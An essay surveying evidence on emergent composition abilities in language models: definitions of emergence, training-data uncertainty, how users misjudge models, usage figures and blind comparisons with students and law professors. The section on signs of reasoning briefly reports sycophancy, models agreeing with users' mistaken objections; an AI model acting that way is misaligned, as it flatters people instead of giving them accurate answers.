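# Essays, Analogies, Step-by-Step Reasoning and Stories in Language Models: What the Evidence Shows

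## The four abilities and what "emergent" means

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write, answer questions and hold conversations. These models can also write argued essays, draw analogies that nobody appears to have taught them, reason in steps about unfamiliar problems, and join many events or sources into one coherent account. Researchers often call such abilities emergent, and some people regard these four as the most consequential and most hazardous that language models have.

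Judging that view requires knowing what counts as one of these abilities, how people observe them, and why people think they are important and dangerous. Even defining the abilities takes some groundwork, because several of the terms used, especially "emergent", have more than one meaning in the research literature.

### Training, prompting and chains of thought

The network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training begins with random weights. The network receives a passage such as "apples grow on", and the training procedure compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p, where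 p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. With p at 0.5 the error is about 0.69, and with p at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average error over a very large body of text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that no programmer enters a fact such as "apples grow on trees" by hand. The weights come to encode such facts because doing so improves the predictions.

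To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand such rounds.

Developers call this first stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the next stage, post-training, developers may continue training the model on chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers can therefore use post-training to deliberately target an ability that nobody aimed at in pre-training.

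A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe prompting as a way to have the model do a task by continuing the text, without further training or changes to its weights. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the real question. For example, if the prompt contains two film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", followed by a third without a label, the model will usually supply the label. Researchers call this use of examples or instructions in the prompt in-context learning.

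A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a strained justification for each line. A model with a chain of thought first went through the clues, then listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean. Written steps can help because each one becomes part of the input for every later token. The steps may or may not faithfully report what produced the answer.

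At first users had to ask for such steps or show an example of them. Developers later trained "reasoning models", usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example. These models need more computation for each answer, and they can still write many irrelevant or repetitive steps.

### Composition

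The four abilities have composition in common. Composition means combining known parts (facts, rules, skills, styles) into a whole that the model did not learn as a whole. The smallest case joins two facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) gives the example that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, from which it follows that Barack's wife was born in 1964. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) puts the general pattern in symbols:

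(A, r₁, B) ∧ (B, r₂, C) ⇒ (A, r₃, C)

Here A is Barack, B is Michelle and C is 1964. The relation r₁ is "has as wife", r₂ is "was born in", and r₃ is the joined relation, "has a wife born in". A question that requires such a join is called a multi-hop question.

Essays, analogies, worked solutions and stories require more than a chain of two links. The writer has to select a few parts from many candidates and relate them to each other, and the whole has to meet a condition that no single sentence can satisfy.

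An essay might discuss whether a small town should give up its library's Saturday opening to pay for an evening bus. The relevant parts might be the cost of each service, who uses it, and what else those people could do. The relations are the roles these points play in the argument, such as supporting the conclusion or answering an objection. The constraint is consistency. If the second paragraph defends Saturday opening because it serves people who work on weekdays, the fourth cannot offer Tuesday mornings as a fair replacement, even if that paragraph reads well on its own.

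An analogy maps relations from one situation to another, whether or not the objects look alike. For example, someone could explain to a railway manager why a hospital keeps some beds empty by comparing them to the spare minutes in a timetable. A sudden intake of patients corresponds to a late train, and without slack, each disturbance spreads to whatever comes next. Beds and minutes don't resemble each other, but in both cases unused capacity keeps a disturbance from spreading. The correspondences must also be consistent with one another. Matching the empty bed with an empty seat looks more natural, but the explanation then fails because an empty seat doesn't absorb delay.

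One example of a multi-step solution in a new domain is scheduling cheesemaking on an imaginary island with five-day weeks. The ferry sails on days 2 and 5 of each week, a cheese takes eight days to ripen, and the cheesemaker wants it to be ready on a sailing day. Eight days is one island week plus three days, so a cheese started on day 2 is ready on a day 5, one started on day 4 is ready on a day 2, and no other starting day works. The solver has to apply familiar remainder arithmetic to an unfamiliar calendar. Starting on day 1 allows enough time for ripening, but the cheese is ready on a day 4, when no ferry sails.

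Events in a story must meet the same demands. If a woman burns her brother's letter in March, she cannot reread it in May unless the story has mentioned a copy. The ending must follow from what the characters knew and did, and perhaps also surprise the reader. Likewise, someone who reconstructs a warehouse fire from a shift log, an alarm record and two witness statements has to decide which details matter, put them in order, and correct for the alarm's clock, which was running eleven minutes fast. This ability is called narrative synthesis, which here means building one coherent account, fictional or factual. The term also refers to a method of summarising a group of research studies in words.

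Recall, translation and filling in a template usually demand much less of a model than essays, analogies, step-by-step reasoning or stories. To give the year of a treaty, a model only has to retrieve one fact. A translation takes its points and their order from the original text. In a form letter, the relations between the parts are already fixed, and the model only has to fill in details such as names.

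The border is not sharp, though. A translator who keeps both the sense and the rhyme of a poem must select and balance as much as many essayists do. And an essay on why Hamlet delays can follow the same line of argument as thousands of school essays, which makes it closer to a template than its length suggests. Even the layout of an essay (claim, reasons, objection, reply) is a loose template. It seems better to ask how much of the selecting and relating a task left to the writer than to sort texts by type. The finished text will not always show this, because a model could produce the same paragraph by assembling it or by reproducing something close to it.

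### Two senses of "emergent"

George Henry Lewes coined the word "emergent" in 1877, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The physicist Philip Anderson made the idea widely known with his 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that large aggregates of particles have properties that nobody can work out by simple extrapolation from a few particles.

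In the broad sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody trained for directly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes such behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its main example is in-context learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Users could adapt GPT-3 to a new task by describing the task in the prompt, which its developers had neither trained for nor expected. CSET uses the term even more broadly. It counts every ability a network acquires as emergent, because people design only the network's structure and training procedure and find out afterwards what it can do. That is a reasonable description of neural networks, but it does not distinguish these four abilities from any others.

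In the narrow sense, used by Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Size here means mainly the amount of computation used in training and the number of parameters. Performance stays near chance until models reach some threshold size, then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have given a wrong forecast. CSET notes that the definition omits suddenness, although the rest of Wei and colleagues' paper makes clear that gradual improvement does not qualify. Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored.

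An ability can be emergent in one sense but not the other. If no developer trained a family of models to draw analogies, and their analogies get a little better with every increase in size, the ability is emergent in the broad sense but not the narrow one. The reverse also occurs. The list of emergent abilities compiled by Wei and colleagues includes following instructions and adding eight-digit numbers with the help of written intermediate results. Developers had deliberately taught both by fine-tuning, but they still count as emergent because the training helped only above a certain size. A sharp improvement with size is therefore no reason to think that a model has gone beyond its training.

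*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition by size gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. In its example, developers who only ever use large models would never see a small one fail, so they would have no curve of performance against size, though their models would have the same abilities. The objection is sound for the broad sense of "emergent". Wei and colleagues, however, were asking about prediction, for which the comparison with smaller models is essential.

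The two meanings of "emergent" also raise different practical worries. If abilities jump with size, nobody can be sure what the next, larger model will do. If abilities arise without anyone aiming for them, nobody can be sure what models already in use can do either, because testers look for the abilities they have thought of.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, are dissatisfied with both usages. They argue that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when a new, shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities without tracking any molecule. This kind of emergence need not be abrupt. For language models, they would reserve the word for cases where success at a task comes with new, simplified representations inside the network, and use "learning"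 or other familiar terms for most other cases. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The standard is demanding because it requires evidence from inside the model, which no essay or test score can provide alone.

### What makes a task novel

The broad sense also has a weakness, because "trained for" is ambiguous. In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four uses of "emergent" in the field. One means that the model learned something from its training text, which is nearly the opposite of the broad sense. They also distinguish two versions of the broad sense. It can mean that the training text contained nothing that would teach the ability, or only that the developers did not know the text contained such material. On the weaker reading, an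 ability can count as emergent even if the training text taught it. ChatGPT could produce plausible though often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many records of chess games are on the web.

Post-training complicates the use of "emergent" because it can train these abilities directly. When developers reward correct chains of thought in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning in mathematics is a trained ability. Similarly, people who choose the better of two essays for a model's training are in effect training it to write essays. Transfer to problems that the rewards did not cover, such as a complicated inheritance case, could still be emergent in the broad sense.

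Whether a task is novel therefore matters a great deal. A task is novel if the model could not have copied its solution, or nearly copied it, from the training text. Composition requires only that the whole be new, so an essay can be novel even if every fact in it appears somewhere on the web. The level at which a task is new also matters. The ferry and the cheese above may never have appeared together before, but textbooks are full of remainder problems, and a model that has learned to solve those needs only to recognise another one with unfamiliar details. Even the birth year of Barack's wife is a poor test of joining two facts, since many biographies probably state the combined fact directly.

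Verification is hard because outsiders mostly cannot see the training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Rogers and Luccioni argue that access would not be enough. Researchers can search the text for exact matches, but they have no established method for deciding whether something in it was similar enough to have taught the answer. Even a newly written test may closely resemble an old one. Some of the training text may also never have been public. Until the spring of 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what customers sent through its programming interface, including many researchers' trickiest test cases.

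Rogers and Luccioni conclude from this that there was no evidence for emergence in the strong sense, where the training text contained nothing to learn the ability from. This is a fair statement about the burden of proof, but it does not show that models copy, and a critic who explains a particular success by copying needs evidence too. Researchers can partly get around the obstacle. They can keep the reasoning of a known test and change its surface details, though they may change too little. They can train small models on text that they control completely, though large models may not behave the same way. Or they can set a problem that nobody has solved. No text would contain the solution, but two papers that nobody had read together might each contain half of it, and combining the halves would itself be composition.

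## What users see in conversations and usage records

Most users have less evidence than researchers do. They see their prompt and the model's reply, but not the training text or the calculation that produced the reply. Many chat products also let the model search the web or open files, so users may not see all the material the model used. They still form opinions about whether a model can reason, based on signs in the conversation.

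### Signs of reasoning in a conversation

When a model gives a relevant example that a user has never seen, the user may conclude that it grasped the concept and built a case to fit, though it could have made a small change to a familiar example. Suppose someone asks what "moral hazard" means, and the model describes a man who stops locking his bicycle once he has insured it. Textbooks contain many examples of people who grow careless with insured cars and phones, and the model could have replaced the car with a bicycle. The example would be better evidence of understanding if the user had imposed an odd condition, such as setting it in a monastery where nobody owns anything.

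Users are also impressed by an argument that stays consistent for eight hundred words, but training directly rewards this consistency because human-written text is mostly consistent. An essay can also avoid contradiction by claiming very little. For example, "Schools should combine clear rules on phones with some flexibility" is compatible with almost any later paragraph. Consistency is more impressive when the essay makes claims that could conflict, such as a budget in the second paragraph that limits the proposals in the fifth.

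Recovery from an objection may be the most persuasive sign, because it looks like thinking on the spot. When a teacher points out that the model's plan for a school trip ignores a pupil who uses a wheelchair, and the model produces a better plan, most of the improvement comes from the teacher having named the fault. Models also tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. The teacher could check for it by raising a bad objection, such as that a coach with 40 seats is too small for 38 people. If the model apologises and adds a second coach, its earlier recovery is weak evidence.

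A model that does reason would show all these signs too. How strongly they support reasoning depends on how much more often it would show them than a model that takes a shortcut. If a reasoning model would give a fitting example 95% of the time and a shortcut model 80% of the time, seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who thought reasoning was 50% likely should now think it about 54% likely.

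### Evidence by demonstration

The best-known collection of such signs is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They did not know what was in its training data and assumed that it might have seen every existing benchmark, so they made up unusual tasks and printed the replies. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in technical documents. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square with the laptop on top. The researchers concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

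This is evidence by demonstration, which is good for showing that something is possible. One valid proof in rhyme, for example, is enough to show that a language model can write one. Demonstrations are much weaker evidence of what a model can usually do.

Part of the problem is selection. If a model succeeds on one attempt in five, someone who tries ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting at least one success to publish. This can happen without dishonesty, because people remember and share striking replies. Bubeck and colleagues also described failures, for example in arithmetic and planning, but readers cannot work out a failure rate for most of their demonstrations. Outsiders couldn't measure one either, because they had no access to that early version of the model.

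The prompt can also supply part of the answer. Asking for a *stable* pile already identifies the property that matters. In a longer exchange, a user who asks "are you sure about the eggs?" has pointed to the weak part of the answer, and a user who rewords the question until the reply improves may have put much of the solution into the final wording.

Unusual tasks only partly solve the problem of not knowing what a model was trained on. Probably nobody had written about that exact pile of objects, but plenty of people have explained how to spread a weight over fragile things. I still would not call the answer about the eggs mere copying, since choosing the right method for a strange set of objects takes a modest amount of composition.

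### How people judge ability from a few answers

People who watch a demonstration guess what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses through an online survey. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs likely to cause one. A statistical model fitted to the survey predicted that participants would revise more often after a wrong answer (an average probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32).

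The researchers then compared the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. For example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about where Claire was playing after several position swaps in a football team. People who saw a correct answer of this kind became more confident that the model would correctly answer a nearly identical question about Alice, which it got wrong.

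Each model received a score for how well expectations fitted its answers. With b for the expected probability of success, and y equal to 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, the score for one question before rescaling is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α sets how heavily mistakes count. At α = 1, which describes a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca the worst, 0.466. At α = 99, which describes a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues infer that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes matter a lot.

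The reported figures do show a reversal, but it is very small, and GPT-4 still scored best at a threshold of 90%. At α = 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 therefore mean that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that the models got wrong. This misplaced trust hardly varied between the eight models, and it seems to me more important than their ranking.

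Users normally see an explanation along with an answer, which might help them judge it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. Participants who read ordinary explanations reached 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%, so readers received little of the models' information about which answers were right.

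Other participants saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants' confidence rose with length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. Across the three models, that ability was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies.

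Some of the overconfidence in this study may come from its choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants could not have known the set was so hard. This does not explain the effect of length, because the researchers balanced the styles across the same questions. Most participants also lacked expert knowledge and could not ask follow-up questions. An accountant would probably be better at judging a long answer about depreciation.

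Even someone who knows the subject can misjudge a model by testing it like a student. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A few questions are enough to test a model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways people do. The researchers call it potemkin understanding when a model passes questions that would prove understanding in a person but still has the concept wrong.

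Researchers tested Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, Claude-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time to edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. They were wrong about whether a given example fitted the concept about 27% of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means chance. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified them as non-rhyming.

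In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it agreed no more than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61, while two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.04 and 0.03. A model can still make the same mistake twice, and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than most of the others at applying concepts.

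Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, so their claim that no human would fail in this way rests on their own judgement of examples. But teachers know students who can recite definitions they cannot use. The models are also old by now, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Whatever the rates, a good definition from a model is a reason to ask it to apply the concept.

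### What usage counts show

Records of millions of conversations avoid the problem of selected examples. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), classified conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts practical guidance at about 29%, and seeking information and writing at 24% each. Tutoring alone accounted for roughly 10% of all messages, and writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages.

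OpenAI now publishes monthly figures for personal accounts. In September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), guidance accounted for 28.1% of messages, writing for 21.4% and seeking information for 20.2%. These figures are less exact than the decimals suggest. The monthly series and the 2025 paper use the same instructions for their automatic classifier, yet the paper put seeking information at 24% by mid-2025, while the series gives 18.3% for June 2025. They sample messages differently, which may explain some of the gap.

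In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. In conversations about coursework, documents and reports made up 21% and academic papers another 6%. More than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and much of that writing was fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry.

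Requests for text and explanation are clearly very common. It is harder to tell how many call for composition, because the usage categories don't separate original arguments from tidied-up emails. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports that 61.5% of the more than 800,000 work messages in an OpenAI study concerned generic work such as writing emails, summarising texts and arranging meetings. In much of that work, the model has little to select or relate.

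Use of reasoning models is growing, at least among businesses. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. However, a request to a reasoning model can be for a simple email. OpenAI also compared 19 kinds of department and found that use tended to grow faster where the newer model had improved more on a benchmark of professional tasks. The correlation was only 0.34, which could easily arise by chance with so few departments.

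Counts like these don't measure quality. Anthropic found that 93% of Claude conversations produced some output, but a wrong explanation counts as an output. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) reported this as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes", although nobody had measured usefulness. Exame notes that OpenAI's study also did not record whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether an expert had checked it.

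Companies have some information on quality, but it is not independent. In its January edition, Anthropic (2026) included a measure of how successful Claude was, based on asking Claude about the transcripts. In the survey behind the June edition, 69% of respondents reported that AI had improved the quality of their work. They were regular users judging their own results, and the experiments above give reason to doubt such judgements. A fairer estimate requires readers who judge the texts without knowing who wrote them, though their ratings would not measure whether people learn from the texts or are persuaded by them.

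### A better test for a user

A user can learn more about a model from half an hour of planned questions than from months of being impressed by its answers. The following example tests analogy with an unusual pair of subjects, so that the model is less likely to repeat a ready-made answer.

Suppose a user asks the model to explain to a baker, by analogy, why a community choir should not move all its experienced singers out of the beginners' group at once. The prompt should not suggest what to compare the singers with. The model might pick a sourdough starter, the portion of live dough a baker keeps back each day to raise the next batch. The analogy sounds apt, and most users would not test it further.

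Next, the user asks for the mapping relation by relation. A good reply matches the dough held back with the singers who stay, and the fresh flour with the newcomers. It also has to match the way yeast spreads from the old dough into the new flour with the way newcomers learn when to come in by singing beside people who already know. Baking the whole jar corresponds to moving everyone up. A reply that only says that both bread and choirs "need time to rise" matches words but omits the reason for keeping anyone back.

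The user then asks where the analogy fails. Dough loses nothing by staying in the jar, but a singer who stays misses a season of harder music. A conductor can also teach newcomers directly. A warning that "no analogy is perfect" wouldn't help the user, because it applies to every analogy.

The user then changes one premise so that all the newcomers are from another choir and already know when to come in. The reason for holding singers back disappears, as it would for a baker whose flour already contained enough live yeast. A model that still recommends holding them back for the same reason has not applied the analogy's relation to the changed case. It also helps to try an irrelevant change, such as moving rehearsals from Tuesday to Thursday, because a model that revises its advice after every change would otherwise pass the test.

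Finally, the user repeats the test in fresh conversations, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. The user starts some of these with the changed premise, so that the model cannot rely on its previous reply. In others, the user can paste in an earlier mapping without giving its source and ask whether it holds, much as Mancoridis and colleagues had models classify their own examples.

A perfect result is some evidence of reliability, provided that the user decides beforehand what counts as a pass and records every run. A model that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). One that fails a tenth of the time would pass ten in a row about 35% of the time, and the chance of an unbroken streak falls to 4% only at around thirty runs. Even a perfect result doesn't show whether the written mapping matches how the model found the analogy,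 or whether its training text contained something similar.

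## Essays and expert answers judged blind

An argued essay needs fluent sentences and the consistency of the essay about the library and the evening bus. It also needs a thesis, evidence that fits the case, answers to serious objections, and an order that a reader can follow. For example, if someone argues that a city without an underground railway should charge drivers to enter its centre, results from a city with one are weak evidence, because drivers there had another way to travel.

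In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without knowing which ones a person wrote and which ones a model wrote. In some studies, readers mark each text. In others, they see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, usually with the answers in random order and no option to declare a tie. A writer's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, with 50% meaning parity. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were, so a model whose answers were always very slightly better would win 100% of the time. Blinding removes readers' prejudices about who wrote a text, but they can still favour one for being longer or having fewer grammatical mistakes.

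### School essays and university examinations

The first large studies used models that are now old. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compared essays on 90 topics, such as whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete. For each topic, it used one essay that a student had posted on an online forum for writing feedback, one from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and one from ChatGPT running GPT-4. The prompt gave only the topic and a length of about 200 words, so the position and arguments came from the model. In Germany, 111 secondary-school teachers rated the essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria.

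| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| All seven criteria | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

GPT-4's lead was largest in language mastery, at 1.35 points, which is unsurprising because the students were writing in a foreign language. Their English is a weaker explanation for its one-point lead in logic, although teachers may rate an argument more generously when the prose is clean. Herbold and colleagues also found that the AI-written essays had a rigid structure. Every one began its last section with "In conclusion", and their opening sentences were much alike. Teachers may reward a clear layout even if it follows a template, and the researchers said that comparing the arguments themselves would need a more systematic study.

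University markers have a stronger reason to look at the argument, since they award real grades. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 sets of GPT-4 answers to at-home psychology examinations at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 invented students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers did not know about the experiment, and they flagged four of the 63 for any kind of concern. The other submissions earned grades about half a classification boundary, or roughly five percentage points, above those of real students.

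Of the 63 submissions, 46 were sets of four short answers, each up to 200 words long, for three of the five modules. The other 17 were essays of about 1,500 words. In the second-year essay module, the median grade of the model's 14 essays was higher than that of almost every random group of 14 student essays. In the final-year module, the model's three essays received grades towards the lower end and outscored a random group of three student essays 19% of the time. Scarfe and colleagues thought this was consistent with a weakness in abstract reasoning, but they were wary of concluding much from three essays.

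GPT-4 could not reliably write 1,500 words at once, so the researchers asked for 2,000, told it to continue when it stopped short, and joined the two or three replies without adding transitions. Essays made this way could still earn good grades, so either the argument stayed coherent from one reply to the next or coherence had little effect on the grade.

The comparison group is also uncertain, because the real students sat these examinations at home and some had probably used ChatGPT too. Markers may also have suspected some of the 94% of submissions that they did not flag. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for educators, suggests that academics may hesitate to report a suspicion they cannot verify.

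### Law professors compare short answers

The most detailed evidence on how experts judge reasoning comes from contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. There were ten each on particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, and policy, and the other ten were hypotheticals, about how the law applies to invented facts. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there, and the question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

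Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a reasoning model) and NotebookLM (which could look things up in the casebook), answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, mostly between a colleague's answer and a model's, choosing the one they would rather give to a student. They could also flag either answer as so poor that it would harm the student's learning.

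Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM 74.7%. Every one of the 16 judges preferred the models overall, the least enthusiastic in 56% of comparisons. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models, so the best of them was about level. To rank everyone on one scale, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer m a strength ξₘ and sets the probability that m beats n at

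1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

Two equally strong writers each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a gap of about 1.1 gives the stronger one a 75% chance. Gemini ranked first on this scale, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

Judges flagged 3.5% of model answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the professor with the lowest rate would have been a safer source for students than a model.

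The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. These conditions resemble office hours, so the figures are a poor measure of how well a professor can reason about contracts. The judges also worked quickly, taking about 45 seconds per comparison on average in trial runs. An expert can spot a misstated rule in that time, but might miss an exception whose importance becomes clear only on a second reading.

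All the answers were also short. The models were told to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question required it. An answer of that length can state a conclusion, give a reason and perhaps mention one exception. It is too short to have the conflicts between distant paragraphs that make a long essay difficult.

The professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. They labelled only ten as unclear, because the legal standard was vague or because no rule settled the matter. By contrast, study co-author Sarath Sanga says in Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that in law there often isn't a right answer. The models did about equally well on every type of question. Gemini won 74% of comparisons on hypotheticals and 77% on cases and statutes. This could mean that it applied rules as well as it recalled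 them, or that the judges were responding to something all its answers shared, such as polish.

### Whether style explains the preference

Salinas and colleagues tested that second possibility by measuring seven features of each answer: length, structure, nuance, references to legal authority, confidence of tone, ease of reading, and support for the learner. They measured these from words and sentence patterns, not meaning. They then used a statistical model to predict each preference from how the two answers differed on these features. Longer answers won more often, and length was the strongest predictor, even though the researchers had based the models' length limits on the professors' sample answers. Answers that were easier to read won less often, as did those that asked the student questions or offered guidance in steps.

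The researchers sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate. The models consistently won more often than their style predicted, especially in the group with the lowest prediction. Length and the other measured features therefore can't explain the whole preference. Better content may well explain the rest, but counting question marks and long words misses much of what people mean by style, such as whether a paragraph seems carefully written. An answer written in three minutes is likely to seem less careful.

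Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than a general preference for the models would require. For an answer pair in which a share p of the judges chose the model's answer, they set the minimum agreement at |1 − 2p|. This threshold is too low. At p = 0.75 it is 50%, but two judges who each chose the model's answer 75% of the time, independently and without sharing a standard, would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

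On the harder measure, the results differ by question type. Judges agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, well above the 65% or less that independent choices would produce. On hypotheticals they agreed about 65% of the time, only slightly above the roughly 62% that independent choices at Gemini's win rate would produce. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore good for policy questions, where judges had to weigh competing considerations, but weak for hypotheticals. In another analysis, judges chose a professor's answer more often when the other judges had also rated it highly, which supports a shared standard more generally.

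### A newspaper quiz with 86,000 readers

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the *New York Times* published a blind quiz that showed readers five pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair they preferred. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% preferred the model's passages.

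With so many readers, chance alone would move the 54% by only a fraction of a percentage point. The small number of pairs is a more serious limit. There were only five, and a different five might have reversed the result, which adding more readers would not reveal. The readers had also chosen to take part. If the 54% counts people who picked the model's text in at least three of the five pairs, readers may have chosen it in only about 52% of the individual comparisons.

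How the newspaper made the pairs matters more for the question of reasoning. In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger mleddy (2026) quotes the quiz's explanation that a model chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version, so it started from a text whose content was already worked out. mleddy adds that not all the human passages were especially good, and that anyone who reads modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them and so not be judging it blind. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects that longer ones would probably still favour human writers. Some of the human passages came from well-known novelists, and judging fiction raises separate problems.

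In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read objects to treating this result as a turning point, because earlier tests had already found that non-experts are bad at identifying model text and modestly prefer it.

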